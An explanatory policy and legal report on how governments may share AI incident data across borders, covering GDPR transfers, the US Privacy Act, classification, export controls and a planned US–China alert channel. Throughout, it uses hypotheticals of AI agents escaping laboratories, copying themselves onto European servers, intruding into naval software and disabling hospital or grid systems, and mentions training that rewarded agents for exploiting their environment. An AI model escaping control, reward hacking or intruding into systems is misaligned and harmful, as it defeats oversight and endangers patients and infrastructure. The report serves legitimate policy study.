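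The securities text was easier to write because the regulators had exchanged evidence under a common memorandum since 2002 and knew what they wanted to send and why. It also helped that they had enforcement powers and legal duties of secrecy at home. An AI security institute that exists only by ministerial decision would find it harder to satisfy a data-protection authority that asks how users can enforce their rights. American participation may still be possible. In 2021 the EDPB gave an opinion on a similar arrangement between the French audit regulator and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up to supervise auditors.

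### The public-interest exception

Suppose a chatbot is drawing teenagers in France and the United States into the same suicide pact, and a French authority has the messages. Negotiating a data-sharing arrangement would take months. Article 49 of the GDPR lets the authority send the messages at once if the transfer is necessary for "important reasons of public interest".

EU or French law has to recognise that interest. An American interest alone is not enough, although it can coincide with a European one. Examples in the GDPR's recitals include exchanges between competition authorities, between financial supervisors, and between health services tracing a contagious disease. AI incidents are not listed, but the list is not exhaustive, and protecting children from suicide clearly qualifies.

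Sharing personal data about a near miss is harder to justify. In guidance from 2018, the EDPB looked for signs in the law that the EU or the member state wants this kind of cooperation, and treated an international agreement as a good indicator. An authority could point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which provides for exchanges with foreign regulators. Once the Council of Europe's convention is in force, its duty to exchange information on AI risks would be better evidence.

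The EDPB also reads the exceptions narrowly, as mainly for occasional transfers that do not repeat. That description fits a single warning about one incident but not a monthly batch of conversations. The EDPS reached a similar view about ESMA's transfers. An authority that has used the exception several times for the same partner should start negotiating an arrangement.

Another exception allows transfers to protect people's vital interests, but only if the person whose data the authority wants to send is physically or legally unable to consent. It would cover a user who is unconscious in hospital. The GDPR does not let public authorities rely on consent for transfers when they exercise public powers.

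### When a foreign authority asks the company

A foreign authority may write directly to the developer instead of going through the European authorities. Article 48 of the GDPR requires a foreign order to rest on an international agreement. Without one, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the order has no legal force in Europe, but the company may still answer if the ordinary rules allow it. Companies sometimes read Article 48 more strictly, as a ban on answering.

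If the FTC ordered Mistral, a French developer, to produce conversations between its chatbot and teenagers, Mistral's lawyers would work through these steps:

1. **Look for an agreement that allows direct orders.** Few exist. The EDPB's example is the Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol, which is not in force. If an agreement only provides for cooperation between authorities, Mistral should generally refer the FTC to the French authority.
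2. **Find a legal basis for the disclosure.** The request itself is not one. Mistral could not rely on its contract with the users, and consent will usually be inappropriate. A threat to a user's life may be enough. The company's own legitimate interests will do only in exceptional circumstances.
3. **Find a ground for the transfer.** The same list applies as for public authorities: adequacy, safeguards, then the exceptions.

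In the second step, Mistral might argue that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding American penalties. The EDPB rejected this argument in an earlier opinion on American criminal orders, because users' rights outweighed the company's interest. A company also may not store conversations just to answer the police later if it does not need them for its own business.

Article 48 of the GDPR affects European developers most, so it matters less for AI, where most leading developers outside China are American. If the FTC asks OpenAI in San Francisco for conversations that its Irish subsidiary holds, the order goes to a company in the FTC's own country, and Article 48 does not apply. The subsidiary still needs a legal ground to transfer the data to its parent. The Data Privacy Framework may provide one if the parent has certified.

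### British transfers after the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on transferring personal data abroad, with effect from February 2026. Protection abroad must now be "not materially lower" than in the UK, a test that replaces the EU's standard of essential equivalence. Ministers apply this test when they approve a country, and an authority that relies on agreed safeguards applies it "reasonably and proportionately".

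No court has yet shown how far the two standards differ. The new wording probably allows more variation in how countries protect people, but a country that gives them no remedy would likely fail both standards.

The UK treats all EEA countries and the EU's institutions as approved, so the UK AI Security Institute needs no further safeguard to send personal data to the AI Office. In the United States, the UK's approval covers only companies that have joined the British extension of the Data Privacy Framework. It does not cover CAISI, and neither does the EU's version.

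The UK institute could send conversations to CAISI under a binding agreement, a non-binding arrangement that the Information Commissioner has authorised, or a public-interest exception much like the EU's. The 2025 Act makes a binding agreement more convenient because the public bodies that sign it can assess protection once for all the transfers it is meant to cover, without repeating the assessment during an incident. Ministers can also specify by regulation when a transfer counts as necessary for an important public interest. They do not appear to have done so for AI incidents, though doing so would give officials certainty fairly quickly.

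British law has no equivalent of Article 48. A British developer that receives a foreign order applies the ordinary transfer rules, except in serious criminal cases that the CLOUD Act agreement covers.

The UK has a reason to apply the looser test carefully. The European Commission renewed its adequacy decision for the UK in December 2025, after examining the new Act, but it can suspend the decision if protection declines. Critics of the decision would have a good argument if the UK institute routinely forwarded European users' conversations to the US government under that test.

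### What the US Privacy Act restricts

The United States has no general law on exporting personal data, although a rule on bulk data restricts transfers to China and a few other countries. The Privacy Act of 1974 prohibits federal agencies from disclosing a record about a person without that person's written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies.

The Act has two large gaps. It protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does not stop an agency from sending a Brazilian user's conversations to London. It also covers only records in a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or other personal identifier. CAISI would probably file a model's conversations by test run or incident number. If so, the Act's limits on disclosure would not apply even to an American user's messages, though they would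 apply to a complaints database that staff search by name.

When the Act does apply, the most useful exception is "routine use". To use it, an agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register describing a kind of disclosure compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records, and allows 30 days for comments. The FBI's notices already cover disclosures to foreign law-enforcement authorities. An agency that expects to share AI incident data should publish such a notice before an incident, because the comment period would delay sharing afterward.

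Two other exceptions are of limited help. The law enforcement exception covers only authorities within the United States or under its control. The exception for compelling threats to someone's health or safety would allow an emergency warning to a foreign government, but the agency must then send a notice to the person's last known address.

The Act also affects Europeans whose data is sent to the United States. The Judicial Redress Act, which Congress passed in 2016, lets citizens of designated countries sue over some violations, but only for records that their own authorities or companies sent for criminal law enforcement. A user whose messages Dutch police sent to the FBI would have some rights in an American court, but would have none under either Act if the AI Office sent the same messages to CAISI. An EU–US arrangement on AI incidents would have to provide another remedy, such as binding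 arbitration.

### Does removing the names solve the problem?

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so an authority that could truly anonymise a file could send it anywhere, subject to other secrecy rules. Information is anonymous if no one could identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology.

Whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. In 2017 the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, oversaw the rescue of Spain's Banco Popular. It later collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data is not necessarily personal for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify who wrote the comments. The Board still had to tell people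 that Deloitte might receive their comments, because the Board itself could identify them.

An AI authority could cite that ruling to send coded conversations abroad, but a foreign government may have more power than a consultancy to identify the users. In a 2016 case about visitors to German government websites, the Court held that an IP address can be personal data if the website's operator has legal means of getting the visitor's name from the internet provider. By the same logic, coded conversations are probably personal data when held by an American agency that could order the developer to name the account holder.

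Free text is also technically hard to anonymise. In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters at the *New York Times* identified user 4417749, a widow in Georgia, from her searches for people with her surname and services in her town.

Language models have made this kind of detective work much easier. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could infer details such as a Reddit user's location, income or sex from their comments, with up to 85% accuracy on its first guess. In early 2026, Simon Lermen and colleagues used models to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. The best method was right nine times out of ten when it named a match, and it found up to 68% of the matches, compared with almost none for the best older method.

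These experiments used people who had written a lot online, so the rates would be lower for someone with no public profile. But people tell chatbots things they would never post. A conversation that mentions a divorce, a rare illness and a job at a particular school may be enough for a neighbour to identify its author without a model's help. An authority that removes the names from a long conversation should therefore assume that the conversation is still personal data.

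The alternative is to send no conversation at all. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what reports on compromised AI agents should contain. It proposes that standardised reports replace narrative text with broad categories that each cover many incidents. An entry might record "chatbot, self-harm, user under 18" instead of what the user wrote.

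The categories are difficult to choose because a rare combination of fine categories can identify one person, while coarse categories keep the recipient from telling apart incidents with different causes. Differential privacy is one way to publish totals safely. It adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular case is in the data, but the noise may hide the same rare combinations that would have been an early warning. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could submit carefully crafted reports and compare them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident.

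Serious AI incidents are still uncommon, which makes the people involved easier to identify. If a small country has had two deaths linked to chatbots, almost any category that mentions a death will let local journalists identify the families. Pooling reports from many countries would help, as would leaving out the country and the exact date. A version of this works in aviation, where EU law requires authorities to remove identifying details from reports of safety occurrences and protects the people who report them from some kinds of punishment.

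Broad categories are enough to count incidents and spot trends, but not to explain why a model failed. To help explain failures, Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to keep complete message histories and the model's reasoning. They leave open how much of this evidence a report should disclose, but suggest different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for court cases.

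A foreign regulator could often understand how an AI system failed without seeing the user's own conversation. The developer or an AI security institute could write new prompts that trigger the same behaviour and send those with the model's replies. This works for a fault that anyone can reproduce, but works badly if the harm built up over months of conversation with one vulnerable person. In that case the authority will need the conversation itself, which can be sent only on one of the transfer grounds.

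## What do classification and export-control rules hold back?

A government classifies the details of an AI incident when it decides that revealing them would damage national security. It can still share them with an ally, but only through an official authorised to disclose them, and normally only under a security agreement. Export controls hold back less. The United States has had no special control on model weights since 19 November 2026, and American agencies can usually use a licence exception to send technical information to a friendly government. Working details of hacking techniques are the main difficulty.

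### How an AI incident becomes a secret

In the United States, an executive order from 2009 sets the rules for classifying information. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an official to classify information on four conditions:

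- the official has classification authority;
- the government owns, produced or controls the information;
- the information falls into one of eight categories;
- the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

Four of the categories fit AI incidents best.

| What the incident exposes | Category in the order | Example |
|---|---|---|
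| An intelligence source | Intelligence activities, sources and methods | An agency learned of a model's escape by reading a foreign laboratory's messages |
| A military system | Military plans, weapons systems and operations | An agent got into the software a navy uses to schedule repairs |
| A weakness in critical infrastructure | Vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security | A test showed that a model could shut down a common type of grid controller |
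| Help with a weapon | Development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction | A model gave a tester a workable way to make a nerve agent |

The United States can also classify another country's warning under a fifth category, foreign government information. If the British government tells the US government about an incident in confidence, the order presumes that leaking the warning would damage US national security, whatever the warning contains.

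The second condition keeps most of a developer's own files out of the classification system. OpenAI's internal root-cause analysis is not classified, no matter how serious its findings are. The government can classify its own study of the same event, but OpenAI can still publish its analysis. Government testers are likely to produce more incident data, however. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials could classify what they find in those 30 days if it meets the other conditions.

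Officials may also classify a collection of facts even if each fact is harmless on its own. Ten unclassified near-miss reports from electricity companies might together show that one flaw affects most of the grid. A government might therefore be able to share each entry in its AI incident database abroad, but not the whole database.

The order forbids classifying information to hide a breach of the law, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency therefore could not classify an incident just to protect an American developer from bad publicity or a European rival. If there is significant doubt about whether something needs classifying, officials must leave it unclassified.

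### The steps for releasing an American secret

Suppose an AI agent has got into repair-scheduling software on US Navy ships. The Norwegian navy runs the same software, but the US Navy has classified the flaw that let the agent in as Secret, the middle of three levels. American officials must complete four steps before they can give Norway the details.

1. **Check what is classified.** The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are secret. If the advice to install an update is unclassified, Norway can have it without the remaining steps.
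2. **Get a disclosure decision.** The National Disclosure Policy governs the release of classified military information. An official from the part of the Defense Department that produced the information must decide, and must have authority to release information at that level to Norway.
3. **Have a security agreement.** The two governments promise in it to protect each other's secrets. The United States has many such agreements, but a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile explains that it cannot list all the partners because some asked for confidentiality.
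4. **Confirm who will read it.** Norway must vouch in writing for the recipients' security clearances, and they must need the information for their work. A Norwegian AI researcher with the right clearance but no part in securing the ships would not qualify.

The second step involves most of the judgement. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets out five tests. The disclosure must fit American foreign policy and must not put military security at unreasonable risk. Norway must give the information roughly the same protection as the United States does. The benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of the information, and the Navy may send only what Norway needs for the purpose. A June 2026 military computer-security checklist in STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems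 Access* (2026) still cites the directive.

If Norway failed one of the tests, an interagency committee could make an exception. Applicants should allow it ten full working days, which is far too long when an AI agent is still active in a network. The committee also reviews intelligence and visits other countries to see how well they guard secrets, according to a manual on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

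The directive also bars officials from expressing or implying a commitment to share classified military information before someone with authority has approved the disclosure. An American negotiator would need that approval before writing into an AI memorandum that the Navy will warn its partners about every incident.

Some disclosures fall outside the National Disclosure Policy. National intelligence, such as an intercept by the National Security Agency (NSA), follows rules set by the Director of National Intelligence, which require a disclosure to be clearly in the American national interest. A civilian agency needs another agency's consent to pass on that agency's classified information, unless a statute, a directive or the president allows it to do so without consent.

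There are two faster routes for emergencies. The first is in the executive order, under which an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible to see it, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The wording does not exclude foreign officials. The exception would apply if an AI agent were disabling hospital equipment in Canada, but probably not if it were stealing passwords there.

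The second route is a duty under a 2015 directive, which requires American intelligence agencies to warn intended victims, including foreigners, of an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The United States cited this policy after it warned Russia in March 2024 of a possible attack on concerts in Moscow. An agency may stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its sources. The directive also refers to *intentional* killing, which includes an attack that a terrorist plans with a chatbot's help but may not include deaths caused by an AI agent that cuts a hospital's power while pursuing some other goal.

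### Restricted Data and nuclear weapons

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers information about nuclear weapons. It defines Restricted Data as information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material that goes into them, or using that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to mark it, unless the government has declassified it.

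The government has long maintained that this applies even to ideas that private citizens work out on their own. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

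In the government's view, a chatbot that correctly explained part of a warhead's design to a user would have produced Restricted Data on a private company's servers. Neither the developer nor CAISI could lawfully email the conversation to the UK AI Security Institute as proof that a safeguard had failed.

The Atomic Energy Act allows the United States to share weapon-design information only under a special agreement, with a country that has already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. The UK has had such an agreement since 1958, but American officials would still have to send the conversation to cleared nuclear specialists there rather than to the AI institute's ordinary staff. Canada has no nuclear weapons, so it does not qualify. American officials could probably tell Canada that the model had failed a nuclear-safety test, but could not share the model's answers.

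These rules still allow some useful cooperation. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations by writing a list of warning signs that it could lawfully give the company. After an incident, governments could exchange a similar list without sending the conversation itself abroad.

### When the second country may not warn the third

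Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that an AI agent has escaped from a foreign laboratory and copied itself onto servers across Europe. The NSA sends a report to British intelligence under originator control. British analysts recognise that one of the server addresses in it belongs to a hospital in Norway.

The UK needs US consent before it can warn Norway, even though Norway is a close ally of both countries and has its own security agreement with Washington. If the British had also detected the agent with their own sensors, they could share that data. But a warning that arrived an hour after the NSA's report might still reveal that there was an intercept.

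Originator control also applies to new documents that contain the originator's information. In 2014 Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to let the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, inspect a report on how it handled American requests for bank-transfer data. A European supervisory body had written the report, but it contained information from the US Treasury, which would not consent to her seeing it. Similarly, a British analysis of an AI incident may need American approval if one paragraph draws on the NSA's report.

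The rule helps protect sources, because the British usually cannot judge, as the NSA can, whether a warning would give away its source. The rule can also protect people from misuse of information. Canadian police gave American agencies inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without the usual restrictions on its use. In 2002 the United States sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on that information.

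Courts sometimes make exceptions to the rule. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told the UK about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. An American court had already accepted his account of the mistreatment. Parliament responded in 2013 by making it much harder to obtain intelligence material through the courts. A hospital that sued to find out what the government had known about an escaped AI agent would now have little chance of seeing an ally's report.

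### The Official Secrets Act 1989

Government policy sets British classification labels such as Secret and Top Secret, but the criminal penalties come from the Official Secrets Act 1989, under which certain disclosures carry up to two years in prison. The Act applies to civil servants and government contractors, so it covers the staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

Section 3 matters most for incident data from abroad. It criminalises damaging disclosures, made without lawful authority, of confidential information obtained from another state or an international organisation. The prosecution may not need separate evidence of damage, because the information's confidentiality can be enough. A British official who warned the Norwegian hospital on her own initiative would risk prosecution under this section.

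The Official Secrets Act 1989 leaves the government itself free to share information. A civil servant has lawful authority to disclose it when acting in accordance with her official duty, so she would commit no offence by sending a warning that her department had approved. But the Act does not let her make that decision alone. In 2002 the House of Lords held, in a case against the former intelligence officer David Shayler, that a defendant charged under the Act's provisions on intelligence cannot argue that the disclosure was in the public interest. Someone who breaches a company's confidence to save lives can make that argument.

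Section 6 deals with British secrets that leak from another government. If the UK gave Canada a confidential report on an AI attack and it leaked there, a person in Britain who knowingly made a damaging disclosure of it could be prosecuted. This gives the UK some protection at home after it shares a report, but abroad the UK has to rely on the recipient's law.

### EU classified information

The EU has four levels of classification, from Restricted to Top Secret. The European Commission's 2015 security rules normally let it send classified information to a non-EU country only under a security-of-information agreement or, generally for the lowest level, an administrative arrangement. The body that produced the information must also consent in writing. The EU has such agreements with the United States, Canada and Norway, among others, and has had one with the UK since 2021.

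These agreements do not replace the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 of the AI Act requires. If a classified assessment contained a developer's trade secrets, the developer could still object to a transfer that did not meet that article's conditions.

Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If German intelligence discovered an escaped AI agent, Germany could decline to tell the Commission, which would then have no information to share with the United States.

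### What a secure channel solves

The 2026 UK–Canada partnership includes Five Eyes channels, so the two countries don't have to arrange most of the steps above during an incident. The five countries already have security agreements, cleared staff, protected networks and shared markings that show which countries may read a document. A British analyst can send a secret assessment to Ottawa within minutes if its markings allow it.

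The channel can also lead to public advice. According to the Cabinet Office, the Five Eyes cyber-security partnership called on organisations in June 2026 to act on the fast-changing cyber risks from AI. Such advice reaches companies and governments that could not see the intelligence behind it.

Five Eyes channels leave out many of the countries that would have to act, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Norway and the EU countries. Within the member countries, the channels exclude anyone without the right clearance. That may include a regulator's lawyers, some researchers at the AI institutes and the developer's own engineers, so the people who could fix the model might be among the last to learn what it had done.

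NATO offers a wider channel, with 32 members including Norway and most of the EU. It has common security rules, which the United States applies to NATO documents through a special instruction, according to a regulation posted on CustomsMobile. A NATO channel would still leave out Ireland and the Asian partners.

### When a root-cause analysis counts as an export

Export controls also apply to unclassified information. The US Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending it to a foreign ministry is an export, just as sending it to a foreign company is. Showing it to a foreigner inside the United States is also an export, under a definition that CustomsMobile reproduces. For example, letting a British official read a controlled analysis in a Washington office is an export.

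Most of a root-cause analysis probably needs no licence. No entry on the control list appears to cover an explanation of how training rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and information that a company has published is generally outside the rules. The analysis is more likely to contain controlled technology if it describes:

- how a model developed "intrusion software", meaning software that evades or defeats a computer's defences in order to take data or run outside instructions;
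- how to produce a listed pathogen or toxic chemical;
- the design of an advanced AI chip, if a hardware fault contributed to the incident.

Details of a weapon or other military item may instead fall under the State Department's arms-export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the main export-control system, does not apply its regulations to items under the State Department's exclusive control.

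British and EU export-control lists contain similar entries for hacking technology because both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 countries on controlling arms and dual-use goods.

### The end of the control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Exporting those weights to many destinations would have required a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

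The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months, and lawyers were unsure how much of it still mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this uncertainty by formally rescinding the rule on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the classification for model weights has been removed.

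The general rules still apply to unpublished weights. An exporter may need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, a blacklisted organisation, or a recipient it knows will use them for certain military or weapons purposes. The Bureau can also tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. These rules would not normally stop a developer from giving the UK institute a copy of a model so that the institute could reproduce an incident.

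The new rule mainly covers chips and remote access to them. It could also affect an incident file that describes a hardware problem, because exporting technology related to advanced chips to Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand now generally requires a licence.

### Exceptions for governments

The two licence exceptions that matter for incident data are GOV, which covers several kinds of transfer involving governments, and ACE, which covers cybersecurity items. The table gives the terms of GOV as of June 2026 and ACE as of August 2026.

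| Transfer | Exception | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US agency to a foreign government | GOV, paragraph (b) | Must serve the agency's official use or a lawful US government programme with foreign governments |
| Developer to a foreign government, in support of such a programme | GOV, paragraph (b) | Needs a contract with the US agency and its written authorisation; excludes items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons |
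| Developer to a friendly government's agency | GOV, paragraph (c) | Excludes cybersecurity items, among others |
| Anyone to a foreign government, for hacking tools and related technology | ACE | Excludes many governments, including those of China, Russia and the Gulf states |

The first exception is the most useful. Under eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an agency may export items to carry out a programme that is "authorized by law" and under the president's control. CAISI could probably treat its work with the UK institute as such a programme, even though the 2024 memorandum is not binding. A neighbouring paragraph accepts an "arrangement" that is "in operation" as well as an agreement in force.

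This exception does not override other statutes, so the Trade Secrets Act can still block an agency from sharing an analysis that needs no export licence. An agency also may not use the exception to forward something on behalf of a private party, so OpenAI could not avoid its own licensing duties by asking CAISI to pass controlled technology to the UK government.

Paragraph (c) allows a developer to send many items directly to the agencies of about 40 "cooperating governments", including the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, probably does not qualify. An international body qualifies only if all its member governments are on the list, and the rule names the EU's aviation safety agency as one that does not. Cyprus is in the EU but not on the list, so the Commission presumably does not qualify either.

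Hacking techniques fall under separate rules, which are less strict than they first appear. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* allows exports to most allied governments but generally not to governments in Country Group D, which includes China, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It makes exceptions for a few places, such as Israel and Taiwan, whose national incident-response teams may receive cybersecurity items to deal with an incident.

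A separate note excludes some information from export control if it is shared for "cyber incident response". The law firm DLA Piper (2021) quotes the definition: exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), the exclusion applies whether or not the recipient is a government. It covers technology for developing intrusion software but not the other controlled items that a file might contain, such as a finished program for delivering the attack.

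The definition also depends on what the recipient does. A developer could explain an agent's technique to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps victims repair their systems. Sending the same explanation to a regulator deciding whether to impose a fine, or to an institute wanting to improve its tests, would be less likely to meet the definition. Those recipients would need to show some role in the repair, or the developer would have to use a licence exception.

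### Does secrecy delay warnings too much?

One security reason for these limits is that someone could learn from an incident file how to repeat the incident. Thurnherr argues that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that leaked test results could lead hostile groups to research they would not otherwise have thought promising. Criminals can also use the methods that testers use to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Releasing only the safety-related part of a finding is difficult because research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

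Governments may also withhold incident data to protect their intelligence sources. Warning a victim may reveal to a laboratory that someone is reading its messages. If it does, the laboratory will change how it communicates, and the government may miss the next escape and be unable to warn anyone.

Critics reply that officials classify far more than these arguments justify. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much, while nobody was held responsible for the long-term harm of classifying too much. The American government has accepted at least part of this criticism. The White House's *Making Classification a Two-Way Street* described the 2009 executive order as a response to overclassification, and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010.

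Correcting a wrong classification is slow. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for a decision from the government's final review panel in August 2026, and over half had reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline. These figures reflect delays in declassification. They don't measure how many warnings arrive late, since officials can release a secret to an ally without declassifying it. But a foreign government that thinks a report is wrongly classified has little recourse, and the executive order bars it from asking American intelligence agencies for a declassification review.

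The case of EternalBlue, a flaw in Microsoft Windows, shows the harm a late warning can do. The NSA knew of the flaw for years and used it for spying. It told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Critics blame the NSA's silence, and an earlier warning would have given everyone more time, though the hospitals had also failed to install Microsoft's fix. The NSA had kept the flaw secret because it was useful, not because an official had overclassified a document.

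American agencies now use a formal process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw, weighing the benefits of exploiting it against the danger to people who use the affected product. Under the policy that the White House published in 2017, officials should normally disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in keeping it secret for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Flaws that AI models discover during government tests could go through the same process.

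Classification does not appear to have delayed the warnings about the AI incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic held the important facts and decided when to release them. The criticism of classification will be stronger if governments do more of the testing in classified settings, because the first people to see a dangerous failure may be officials who need permission to disclose it.

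## What may the United States and China lawfully tell each other?

The United States and China can lawfully warn each other that an AI incident has happened and share anything already public. Sharing more usually requires special approval, because both countries protect company secrets and classified information and have no public agreement on keeping each other's secrets. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have published no rules for it, and by early December neither appeared to have announced that it was operating.

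### What the two governments announced

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed the channel to China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he described it as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, and Beijing did not initially say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

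Both governments announced an agreement at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI as one of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Under that item, the two sides would hold an AI dialogue, with the next meeting in November, and "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same sentence but refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

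Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

| | Chinese statement | White House fact sheet | Bessent's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "AI incidents" | "SI incidents" | Serious incidents involving a country's own models |
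| Operator | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deadline | Not stated | Not stated | "Promptly" |
| Confidentiality | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Status | Agreed | Agreed | Expected |

Using "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" probably makes no legal difference, since the White House treats SI as a new word for AI. If the term had its usual meaning of a system far beyond human ability, the American side could argue that no incident so far had involved one.

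Bessent's version of the trigger leaves larger gaps. If American officials saw a Chinese model attacking servers in Brazil, the channel he described would not cover their warning, because the model would not be theirs. It is also unclear whose model it is when criminals in Ohio run a copy downloaded from a Chinese developer. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the announcement did not show how serious an incident must be or what a notification would contain.

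A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The choice of staff matters legally because different agencies work under different restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This suggests that the US Treasury and its Chinese counterparts would run the channel, although they do not normally respond to computer intrusions.

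A 2015 understanding between the two countries was more specific than the published texts of 2026. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that each side should respond promptly, in keeping with its own laws, to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They set up a dialogue between ministers to review those responses and a hotline for unresolved cases. Officials therefore knew who was responsible for an unanswered request, which the published 2026 texts do not establish.

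### The channel's legal form

As far as the public can see, the channel rests on two press statements. On the last day of Xi's visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The statements came out within hours, but neither is a signed text.

The channel is almost certainly a political commitment, with no more legal force than the AI memoranda, because each government issued its own wording and neither promised to send anything in particular. A lawyer could still argue that the countries are bound, since both governments' statements use the word "agree" and the International Court of Justice has treated signed minutes as a treaty.

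The Chinese statement includes a plan for a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between the two countries' militaries, but does not mention one for AI.

If the governments have a written text on the AI channel, Americans may eventually see it, because a text on a crisis channel with China would probably qualify for publication under the amended Case–Zablocki Act.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither government appears to have published terms for the incident channel since then.

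Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contact points, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. He thinks it could work without much trust because the two countries share vulnerabilities. The record of earlier hotlines is less encouraging. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. No treaty obliges China to take such calls or to respond to an AI alert.

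### State secrets and work secrets

China's main secrecy statute is the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in February 2024 with effect from May. Under this law, a state secret is a matter that affects national security or interests and that officials have restricted, through a legal procedure, to certain people for a certain time. The law's categories include science and technology, foreign affairs, defence, and investigations that protect state security. Information about an escaped AI model could fall under several of these categories, especially if the model came from a military laboratory or had reached a government network.

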